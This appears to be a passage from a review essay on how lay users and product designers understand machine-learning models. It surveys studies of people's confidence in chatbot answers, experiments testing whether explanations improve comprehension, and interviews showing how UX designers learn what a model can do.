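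That is a small difference. At this setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. It means that when either model was going to answer incorrectly, people were on average a little over 60% sure it would answer correctly. BERT estimated these beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions; participants did not state them directly. The study gives good evidence that people overgeneralise, but much weaker evidence that they do so more with stronger models.

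### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a chatbot's answers are correct. In one experiment, 41 people each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

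UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, describes two gaps between people's estimates and the model's. The first is in calibration, which means whether answers that someone is 80% sure of are right 80% of the time. People's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure, and it got only 55% of the set right, so people who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident.

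The second gap is in discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who said 55% for every answer would be well calibrated here but unable to discriminate. If we drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random and guessed that the one with the higher confidence was correct, we would be right about 75% of the time using the model's own probabilities, 59% using people's estimates and 50% by tossing a coin. People's advantage over the coin was therefore only about a third of the model's. With trivia questions and GPT-4o mini, the figures were 78% for the model's probabilities and again 59% for people's estimates.

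People seem to have relied partly on the length of the explanations. In a further experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at telling them apart either. Explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence narrowed both gaps.

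Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, the newest being GPT-4 for Vafa and colleagues and GPT-4o mini for Steyvers and colleagues. Their figures don't carry over directly to the chatbots of 2026, which get far more of these questions right. Someone who believes every answer will now be wrong less often, but may get less practice at noticing errors. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey as people learn more about what these models can do.

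### Which mistake does harm

People can be wrong about how a chatbot works and still be right about what it will do. In the Searchlight poll, 51% knew what a hallucination was and 28% chose the right account of how a chatbot answers, so at least 23% knew the first but not the second. If one of them checks a chatbot's references because they think it consults an unreliable database, their mistake does no harm. People can also know how a chatbot works and be wrong about what it will do. Nobody could have predicted, just from knowing that a model predicts the next word, that Llama-2 could answer the Hume question but would fail the one about the stabbing.

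Mishra suspects that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database trust them too much. His figures don't measure this, but it is plausible. Lawyers in New York relied on court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and anyone who thinks a chatbot looks up cases has little reason to suspect that one is invented. In an interview published by Penn State, an expert pointed out that the lawyers could have checked LexisNexis, which holds court cases. Doing so would have prevented the harm whatever they believed about how ChatGPT works.

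This kind of check requires a better source to consult. Without one, participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues gained little by doubting the model. When asked to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they mostly went along with it. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

A wrong explanation of a system can also do harm even when people predict the system's behavior correctly. The Facebook user who thought she wasn't close to her friend could have correctly predicted that the friend's posts wouldn't appear, but she was wrong about the reason and drew a false conclusion about the friendship. The third of Americans who think programmers wrote rules for how chatbots write may predict a chatbot's answers as well as anyone else. But if a chatbot gives dangerous advice, they may expect the company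 to find and delete the rule responsible, even though nobody wrote such a rule.

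## Testing how much explanations improve non-experts' understanding

Researchers have designed many explanations to correct mistaken beliefs about how a system works. The easiest way to check one is to ask people whether they now understand the system, but people often say yes and then fail to predict what it will do. A good experiment takes more steps, and leaving one out hides something:

1. Choose the system and give every group the same one. If the groups use different models, one may score higher only because its model is easier.
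2. Choose the explanation and have a comparison group do without it. Otherwise nobody can separate what people learned from what they would have guessed anyway, such as that a bank prefers applicants with less debt.
3. Test comprehension with questions that have right answers, such as which of two applicants the model will favour. Otherwise someone who only feels informed looks the same as someone who understands.
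4. Ask about felt understanding and trust separately. A combined rating could rise because people liked the system more, even if they understood it no better.
5. Include cases where the model is wrong. If it is right nine times out of ten, someone who agrees with everything will be right 90% of the time, so an explanation that only persuades people will seem to have taught them something.

Few studies do all of this.

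### A bar chart for an admissions program

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) took the first four steps in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. Hao-Fei Cheng, who led this study, is not the Cheng who ran the metaphor survey. Their program sorts applicants for a master's degree into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. It is a linear model, which multiplies each of an applicant's 15 attributes by a weight, adds up the results and picks a category from the total.

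The researchers built four interfaces to explain the program. Two "white-box" interfaces showed in a bar chart how much each attribute contributed to the total. Two "black-box" interfaces showed only the attributes and the decision. One interface of each kind was interactive, so users could, for example, raise an applicant's test score and see whether the decision changed. The static ones let users browse a fixed set of applicants. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes the program uses.

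The 199 participants, about 40 in each group, came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. In five of the 12 test questions, participants predicted the program's decisions, and in four they chose which change would most help an applicant. The other three concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, such as the effect of raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70. Participants couldn't answer these from general knowledge, as they might when guessing that better grades help.

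| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Felt understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

The best interface added 2.87 correct answers, roughly one and a half times the typical spread of scores within a group. Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces beat the plain list, but their regression table shows no significant gain for the static black-box one. They also report that interaction added two correct answers and showing the workings added one. Those figures seem to use a baseline that pools the plain list with the static black-box interface. Comparing the four interfaces directly gives gains of about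 1.6 and 0.7.

People with an interactive interface also spent far longer on the task. The researchers treat this extra time as a drawback, but it could partly explain why these people understood more, since anyone may learn more in ten minutes than in six. Another experiment could test this by giving every group the same amount of time.

How well people felt they understood the program didn't match their scores very well. The bar chart improved their answers but not their sense of understanding, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the program was. People who called themselves more technically literate felt they understood the program better and trusted it more, but they scored no higher. People with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right than those without one, but felt no better informed.

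None of the interfaces significantly changed trust, though with 40 people per group the experiment could have missed a difference of half a point. Some participants objected to an algorithm deciding admissions at all, which a bar chart can't address. One thought the program was reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision", and another wanted to make a case to an admissions officer in person. The hidden attribute names also made some people suspicious, which may have lowered trust in every group.

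### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

The admissions experiment had no independent record of who deserved a place, so nobody could tell when the program made a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) deliberately included mistakes. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model's predictions.

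In the first three experiments, some people saw a model that used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, while others saw one that used eight, including distance from the subway. About half of each group had a "clear" model with visible weights. The rest saw only which features went into a box labelled "model". The researchers constrained the two models to make the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked on the screen.

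The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and then gives her own estimate of $1.15 million. Her error in simulating the model is $100,000, and her deviation from its prediction is $50,000.

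People with the clear two-feature model were the best at simulating it. The effect size, calculated from the published test statistic, is roughly 0.9, which is large. People with the clear eight-feature model were the worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model deviated from its predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model. Those with the clear model said they were more confident in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference nearly disappeared in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied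 the model's predictions.

To test whether people would catch a model's mistakes, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was surely too high. Anyone who could see the model's weights could work out that the bathrooms accounted for $1.05 million of that. Yet people who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the prediction than people who couldn't, and those who saw the weights of the two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. The effect size was only about 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

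In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of clear models didn't appear. The fourth, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and didn't ask people to guess its predictions. Half the participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again did worse at correcting the mistake (an effect of just under 0.4). With the warning, they did about as well as everyone else.

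Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. They didn't measure where people were looking, but the effect of the warning fits this explanation. In the first two experiments, people with hidden models may also have benefited from wrongly assuming that the model would allow for the cramped layout. They guessed that it would predict a lower figure, and their guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate.

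### Explaining a model that is too large to show

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so its workings can't fit on a screen the way a linear model's eight weights can. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) trained a forest of 100 trees to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. Their participants, few of whom had practical knowledge of AI, saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red cells marked facts that raised an applicant's predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

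These numbers come from SHAP, a widely used post-hoc explanation method. It calculates how much each fact about an applicant changes the expected prediction, averaged over every order in which someone could learn the facts. The contributions always add up to the right total, but they can hide how facts interact.

Suppose half of all applicants have a bad credit record, and half of each group, those with good and those with bad records, are self-employed. The model gives a risk of 80% to anyone with both features and 20% to everyone else, so the average is 35%. For an applicant with both, learning about the bad record first raises the expected risk from 35% to 50%. Learning about it second raises it from 50% to 80%. The bad record's contribution is therefore

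(15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points

and being self-employed contributes the other 22.5.

Now take an applicant with a bad record who isn't self-employed. Learning about the record first again adds 15 points, but learning about it second adds nothing, because her risk is 20% either way. The contribution is

(15 + 0) / 2 = 7.5 points

so the cell for her credit record would be red. She might conclude that a clean record would lower her risk, but it would still be 20%. The method has done its sum correctly, and a careful reader can still draw a false counterfactual from it.

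Chromik and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations like these cause an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate how well they understand something until they have to explain it. A moderator took 40 people through the study by video call, and 107 others did it online by themselves. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

| When they rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
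|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Six of the questions asked for the model's prediction to within a range of 20 percentage points, and wrong answers were often close, so people had learned or guessed something about the model. But everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the scores can't show how much the explanations taught them.

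Writing an account of the model significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group. The online group spent less time on the task (6.7 minutes against 10.9) and may have written too quickly to notice the gaps in their accounts. Both groups lowered their ratings sharply after seeing their test results. This is good evidence that people had been overconfident but weaker evidence for the illusion itself, since a bad mark would lower most people's opinion of their own understanding.

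Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, looked at whether similar explanations make people rely on a model more. They had 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another predict whether couples who had met at speed dating would want to meet again. The participants made their predictions alone, then saw the model's and could revise their own. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the model say 80% and moves to 50% has gone a quarter of the way, so the weight she gives to the advice is

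(50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25

Some participants also saw a bar chart showing which facts affected the model's predictions in general (from SHAP) or its prediction for the couple in question (from a similar method called LIME). Others learned after each prediction what the couple had actually wanted.

Learning the outcomes raised the weight people gave to the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimates of the charts' effect ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one differed significantly from zero, so the charts may have had a small effect or none. Neither the charts nor the outcomes improved people's accuracy much. Ahn and colleagues asked participants how easy the charts were to understand, but those ratings can't show whether people misread the charts or understood them and were not influenced by them.

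### Readers with and without a background in AI

An explanation can also impress people who can't understand it. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The viewers were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people from Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The robots made the same moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in plain language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders, another stated only its next action, and the third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers.

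The numbers were Q-values, a program's learned estimates of the future reward each available action will bring. They show which action the program rates highest but not how it arrived at that rating.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that stated its actions, but they ranked it as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose a fault, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one explained. The people without an AI background generally preferred plain statements of action, which reassured them that the robot was doing what it said. But they didn't rank that robot as any more intelligent than the one with the numbers. Some were impressed by the numbers because they found them confusing, including one who wrote, "Because I could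 not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the robot with the numbers a higher rank were about twice those of the other group. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons. That seems right for most of them, but a few students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot would pick the action with the highest number. These students could have used the numbers to predict the robot's next move, so a test of such predictions would have separated them from the students who were only impressed.

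The two groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, because one came from a single university course and the other from a website for paid tasks. The researchers checked that they were similar in age and level of education. In the admissions experiment, no interface clearly worked better for people with more education or technical literacy, although groups of 40 are too small to rule out such a difference.

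### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models can turn any of these charts into fluent text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss and Schmitt (2026) showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods in seven decision scenarios, with and without text from a language model. The text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. It helped most among people with the least experience of such charts. A statistical analysis suggests that the text raised trust partly by making people feel they understood more. However, understanding and trust were both self-rated, and people could have given higher ratings because the text was pleasant to read, even if it told them nothing about the model.

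In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an argument about physics or mathematics but mostly not enough to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the model was right.

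The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answers. A second also saw its reasoning trace, the text it produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups read explanations that a second model wrote afterwards, with reasons for the answer in one group and reasons both for and against it in the other. The figures for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's other results.

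| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47%, and people who read arguments for both sides did best, at 41%. These results are more favorable than the paper's description of reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative.

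Each condition produced only about 200 judgements, so the difference between 54% and 60% correct could easily be chance, and the study doesn't settle whether any of these explanations improved people's judgement. It does suggest that arguing both sides is worth testing on a larger group, because only that condition noticeably reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. Participants rated the traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although those who read full traces were among the most accurate.

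The results would look very different if the model were usually right. Suppose it answered 95% of the problems correctly and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table. About 60% of their judgements would be correct without an explanation, and about 73% with a one-sided argument. The explanation would seem to help a lot, even though people had become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

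Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgement, as Steyvers and colleagues found with longer explanations. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers can check a source without having to judge the argument.

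But fluent explanations sometimes improve people's answers as well as their confidence. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without step-by-step explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The sample is tiny, though, and the averages may hide what happened when the model was wrong.

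### From small models to large ones

The experiments on linear models show that non-experts can learn to predict a model's output and to tell which change in the input would make more difference. They predict the output quite well when the model has two features. With 15 features, even the best group in the admissions study got more than a third of the questions wrong. For the random forest, people scored about one question above guessing, and some of that may have come from common sense about who repays loans. In the language-model studies, people judged whether answers were right, which they can sometimes do without knowing how the model produced them. None of the tests covered why training had given a model its weights.

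Interaction is the most likely to work for larger models. People who used the interactive black-box interface got 2.3 more questions right than those who used the plain list, without seeing the model's weights. Anyone with access to a model can change its inputs and observe its outputs. But a linear model is unusually easy to learn about this way. Ten extra points on a test add the same amount to every applicant's total, so what a user learns from one profile applies to the others. In a large network, a few changes may teach a user about only one case.

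Showing the weights is less promising, since even eight seem to have been too many for people estimating apartment prices. For larger models, somebody has to replace the weights with a summary, such as the coloured spreadsheet, and people can understand the summary but still misunderstand the model. When a language model summarises its own reasoning, the summary may also be false.

People's behaviour with hidden models may carry over better to deep networks. As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out, their participants had no reason to think the box on the screen contained a simple formula, and a deep network with the same inputs and predictions would have looked identical to them. This argument applies to a network that predicts prices from eight facts, but not to a chatbot, which takes free text and gives reasons for its answers.

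A test of how well people understand a chatbot could borrow from the admissions study. One group would choose a prompt, change one detail at a time and see how the answer changed. A second group would spend the same amount of time reading the chatbot's explanations of those answers, and a third would have no preparation. All three groups would then predict the chatbot's answers to new prompts, including some that it gets wrong.

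## How product designers learn what a model can and cannot do

In those experiments, researchers chose the charts, coloured cells and warnings. In an ordinary product, a designer decides what the screen shows, when it warns people and what they can do if the model is wrong. To make those decisions well, the designer has to know how the model behaves, although someone else usually built it.

### Why designers call it a material

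Design researchers often call machine learning a "design material", like wood. A furniture maker needs to know that wood splits along the grain and swells in damp rooms, and can learn this by working with it, without studying its chemistry. Someone designing a food diary that recognises meals from photos needs to know which foods the model confuses and whether dim light makes it less accurate, and she can't learn this by reading the model's weights.

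Feng and McDonald (2023), in *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, borrow a three-stage framework in which people prepare a material, make products from it and respond to those products. In machine learning, data scientists usually prepare the model. Designers often receive it finished, without having seen the problems that came up during preparation, and treat it as a black box.

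A model is a less stable design material than wood, because its owner can retrain it while the product is on sale. Whether it is good enough also depends on the use. A summary that leaves out a minor point may suit a librarian skimming reports but mislead someone reading about a drug's side effects. *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) uses its title phrase for what designers need, the ability to link what a technology can do to something of value for users.

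### Designers who say they know very little

Designers apparently don't need much technical knowledge to understand what a model can and cannot do. Yang, Scuito and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating How Experienced UX Designers Effectively Work with Machine Learning*, interviewed 13 people with at least four years' experience of designing products that use machine learning. Nine had worked on products with more than a billion users. Almost all said they knew very little about how machine learning works, and only one had taken a course in it. They didn't think this held back their designs.

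The designers rarely used technical terms. Instead, they described what machine learning could do for users, such as recognising their intent, and named a familiar product that did it, such as autocorrect. They also learned from well-known failures, including Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that annoyed many users. One designer carried several voice assistants around to compare how they responded to the same instruction.

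The interviewees had succeeded without technical training, so the interviews can't show how many others failed for lack of it. The interviews also suggest that access to knowledge mattered. At a few large companies that focused on AI, data scientists constantly showed designers what was newly possible. Designers elsewhere had less contact with data scientists. They seemed to consider fewer alternatives, and relied more on familiar forms such as recommendations and reminders.

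Liao and colleagues review earlier studies in which designers overlooked simple uses of AI, struggled to imagine new ones, or proposed things it couldn't do. A participant in their own study mapped out an ideal customer journey, then learned that parts of it weren't technically feasible.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A designer who can ask a helpful data scientist doesn't need to know the answers herself. But 12 of Liao's 23 participants, or their teams, had worked with models from other companies, whose developers they usually couldn't ask.

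### An accurate classifier that people switched off

One of the designers Yang and colleagues interviewed described a product that failed even though its model worked. His team's product used a classifier to predict whether each incoming message was important. He called the classifier's performance "scary good", but after the release, most users never turned the feature on or soon turned it off.

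Users told the team that they did not know which of their own messages were important, so they saw no reason to trust a machine to pick them out. The team concluded that people were judging the classifier as they would judge a person. Most people thought a stranger given a stack of their messages could not pick out the ones that mattered to them.

The designers kept the same machine learning technology but used it for a different task, sorting messages into a small set of categories, such as promotional material. People could believe that a stranger could do this, and they could also see from the category why a message might not be important. According to Yang and colleagues, the new design was a huge success.

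Suppose both versions classify 95 of every 100 messages correctly, and both misclassify a reminder from the user's dentist. The first version shows her only that the reminder was labeled unimportant. The second files it under promotional material, so she can see that the program classified it as an advertisement. The error rate is the same, but the second version gives her a better idea of which errors to look out for.

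The designer told this story in retrospect and gave no adoption figures, and people may just find categories more useful than a yes or no. Still, studying the classifier more closely would probably not have warned the team, because they had misjudged what people would believe it could do. They redesigned the product to fit that belief instead of trying to correct it.

Testing before release doesn't always catch such problems. Almost all of Yang's designers relied on A/B tests, which compare how groups of users behave when given different versions. In most cases they let users turn a new feature off, which seems to have made the tests easier to pass. A test that mainly checks whether a feature drives users away may not show that they ignore it.

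### Learning from documentation and examples

Companies that offer models to others often publish documents describing what each model is for and where it performs poorly. Liao and colleagues examined how designers use these documents while they are still looking for ideas. The 23 participants, 17 of them designers and the rest user researchers or product managers, imagined working for a social network where people share articles they haven't understood. In this scenario, the company had already bought a model that summarises an article by picking out three of its sentences. Participants had up to 25 minutes to design a feature around it, using the model's documentation and 20 articles with their summaries.

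Seventeen participants proposed showing a summary next to each shared article. Nine participants, including some of the most experienced designers, made the feature depend on the circumstances. One applied it only to longer articles and added a quality check on the summaries. To design this way, they needed to know what makes the model do worse. The documentation warned about conversations and transcripts but didn't answer other questions. One designer wanted to know whether the model suited opinion pieces, couldn't find out, and guessed from the examples that it didn't.

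Some designers also wanted explanations of how the model chose its sentences. One asked whether it gave more weight to numbers, reasoning that numbers would then appear more often in the summaries. An explanation was useful to her if it helped her predict outputs she hadn't seen.

Another designer, working on a panel that would show a summary beside each article, realised that people who saw the summary might not open the article at all. The feature could then make the original problem worse even if the model summarised perfectly, a risk that no document about the model could have revealed.

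Only five of the 23 designers said they understood the model well. The six with little experience designing for AI were more likely to say so, although they had looked at less of the evidence.

| | Less experienced (6 people) | More experienced (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped looking through several examples | 5 | 2 |
| Said they understood the model well | 3 | 2 |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance about once in 300 samples of this size. For the second row it would be about once in 11, so the evidence that less experienced designers are more confident is suggestive at best. The study didn't test what the designers understood, so the six may have judged themselves correctly. Their designs were either simpler or paid less attention to what the model could do, but Liao and colleagues caution against generalising from so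 few people. All 23 had the documentation, so the study can't show how much it helped.

### Learning by training a small model

Feng and McDonald let designers train models themselves, in two-hour video sessions with 27 UX practitioners, 20 of whom had never designed with AI. The participants used Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that runs in a web browser. The user drags in photos sorted into groups and presses a button, and in less than 30 seconds the tool produces a model that sorts new photos into the same groups.

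The designers practised by training a model to recognise dog breeds, using 20 photos of each breed and a test photo chosen to fool the model. One participant saw it misclassify a black and white corgi as a husky, and began to think about how to remove bias from the training photos.

The main task was to design a food diary that works from photos. Everyone received the same 300 pictures of food, sorted three ways: as healthy or unhealthy, by course on a restaurant menu, and into five food groups. Trying out the labels made people think about whom the app would serve. Several objected that what counts as healthy varies between cultures, or between an athlete and a pregnant woman. By the end, 18 thought AI suited the app, 7 were ambivalent and 2 thought it didn't.

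Many participants found the training photos as informative as the model. One noticed that only 14 of the 300 showed fruit and wondered whether 100 more would help. The small number matters because a model that never answered "fruit" but got everything else right would still be correct on 286 of the 300 photos, or 95%, so no one could tell from its overall score that it was useless for recording fruit.

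All the participants had both the photos and the tool, so we can't separate what they learned from each. A comparison group that browsed the photos without training anything could have helped with this. Feng and McDonald also matched participants' remarks to 12 of 18 published guidelines for designing AI products, such as making clear what a system can do. But they didn't test anyone beforehand, and experienced designers may have known some of this already.

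The tool also misled people. For each new photo, it displays a bar for every group, such as 60% protein and 40% grains. These percentages are the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, but many participants thought they were proportions of the food in the picture. If the diary used them that way, it could record a dim photo of plain chicken as two-fifths grain. It might also record a plate of chicken and rice as 100% protein, omitting the rice.

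One participant was unsure whether the bars showed probabilities or proportions, and said the answer would change the whole design. If they were probabilities, users should be able to check and correct the result, whereas proportions would let the app add up a person's diet over time. All participants had called the tool intuitive, but that didn't prevent the mistake.

Twenty-two of the 27 designs borrowed from this display, and 17 reproduced the bar chart itself. The tool helped designers learn about the model, but it also seems to have narrowed their ideas of what to show users.

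Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023), in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, analysed 27 presentations from what appear to be the same sessions, so their results aren't independent evidence. Participants most often named accuracy as something to tell colleagues about, but none reported it directly in their presentations. They showed the bars for single photos instead. The tool could produce a table of accuracy for each food group, but only in an advanced menu, which several people opened, didn't understand and left. A few designs showed the weight of the food, which the model couldn't learn because none of the labels included it.

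Feng and colleagues suggest building a model's errors into the prototypes that designers test on users. If the model recognises 75% of vegetable photos, the prototype would show a wrong answer one time in four. Designers could then see how people react to mistakes before anyone builds the product.

### When people without training build models for real use

Outside such exercises, some people with no formal training in machine learning build and use their own models. Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, interviewed 14 of them and 10 consultants who helped such clients, and surveyed another 98. Most were trained software engineers, but they also included an artist and a botanist.

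Many succeeded, including one man who trained a program to recognise noises in his home, such as the ding of the microwave. The program worked only in his home, which was all he wanted.

Others went wrong before they had trained anything. Most turned their goal directly into a task for the model. The botanist, who wanted to detect whether plants were healthy, planned to film them because biologists judge plants by looking. Consultants spent up to two months working out what a model could realistically learn and whether the result would be worth the cost. One consultant's rule was that two categories are too similar for the model if a person can't tell them apart.

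When a model did badly, most of the untrained builders added more data. None reported removing or simplifying any of the model's features. The consultants started with a simple model and changed one part at a time so they could tell which change caused a problem.

The most serious mistake was treating accuracy as the only measure of success. Suppose a factory wants to predict machine failures and has records of 1,000 days, and a machine failed on 20 of them.

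| Model | Failures predicted | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts that nothing will fail | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Looks for warning signs | 15 of 20 | 30 | 96.5% |

The model with the higher accuracy is worthless. The other makes 35 mistakes instead of 20, but gives warning of most failures.

None of the untrained builders mentioned checking how well a model would do on new data. A program that had memorised 500 messages and their labels would score 100% on those messages but might do no better than guessing on the next one. Yang and colleagues found several cases in which people put a model into use because its accuracy looked good, unaware of such risks. None of the interviewees doubted that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did.

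The survey respondents needed someone to tell them what to test. Only one of the 98 couldn't program, and none blamed their difficulties on a lack of programming skill, so language models that can now write the code for a classifier wouldn't have helped them much.

### Sharing raw examples with engineers

Traditionally, designers specify a program's screens, engineers build them, and each group can ignore the details of the other's work. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), based on interviews with 21 professionals at 14 organisations, argues that this arrangement works badly for AI because users' needs have to shape the model and its training data as well as the screen. If users will photograph dishes from many countries, for example, the training data has to include pictures of those dishes.

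Designers and engineers got round the division between their roles by improvising ways to share details it would normally hide, which the researchers call "leaky abstractions". According to Liao and colleagues' summary of the results, engineers showed designers demonstrations, examples of a model's output and lists of the features that most affected it. Designers used these to check their guesses about when the model would fail.

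When two of Liao's participants had no direct access to a model, they put together a set of test inputs and asked engineers to run them. This is Ashby's method of learning about a sealed box.

An example can also prompt a discussion that a percentage would not. If the food diary app labels a traditional rice dish unhealthy, an engineer may see a gap in the training photos, while a designer may think of the user whose family dinner just got that label. However, the evidence for this way of working comes from interviews, and nobody has compared the products of teams that share examples with those of teams that don't.

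When designers learn about a system also matters. One participant in the study by Feng and colleagues tried to connect a data team with users' needs but didn't know the data well enough until after the product shipped. Another said that data scientists usually build the algorithm first and designers then decide how to present it.

### Choosing a metaphor

Designers can also learn by changing the metaphors they use to think about a model. In *Metaphors for Designers Working with AI*, Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton (2022) name "black box" as one of the metaphors that machine learning relies on, and note that every metaphor draws attention to some things and away from others. Designers may not realise which terms are metaphors, or which of a metaphor's associations are safe to rely on.

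Some of Feng and McDonald's participants expected the food model to keep improving as users corrected it, but the models they trained did not. The word "learning" may have encouraged this mistake, since people who learn keep learning, though the study didn't test that. A designer who thinks of the model as a collection of examples might instead ask which foods are in the collection and who labelled them.

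A metaphor can also guide a whole project. *The Entoptic Field Camera as Metaphor-Driven Research-through-Design with AI Technologies* (2023) explores AI image tools by comparing them with entoptic phenomena, visual effects that arise within the eye, such as floaters. The comparison draws attention to what the model itself adds to a picture. In *Metaphor Gardening* (Murray-Rust, Luce Lupetti and Nicenboim, 2024), students worked with metaphors that directly shaped the prototypes they built. The researchers recommend using several precise metaphors, since one alone would hide too much.

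In *Artificial Intelligence and other Speculative Metaphors*, Blythe, Lindley and Murray-Rust (2025) used a customised chatbot to generate many variants on the phrase "artificial intelligence". They were looking for new ways to think about the technology, and a metaphor can help with that even if it is inaccurate.

This work shows that metaphors influence what designers make, but it is much weaker evidence that metaphors help designers predict a model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by describing the model to one group of designers as a learner and to another as a collection of examples, then asking both groups which photos the food diary will get wrong.

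### Testing by prompting

Designers used to have trouble getting access to a model. When Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E were still new. Nine participants or their teams had explored such models, some by typing requests into a test page, but none could describe a finished result or a settled method. Anyone can now try a chatbot in this way, and a designer can test an idea in minutes without asking an engineer.

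Feng and colleagues suggest treating a general-purpose language model as a rough prototype. A designer uses it to find out what people want, and the team then adapts a model to provide it. This suits the early stages of design, when the team is deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing, but it is a poor way to find out how often the finished product will fail.

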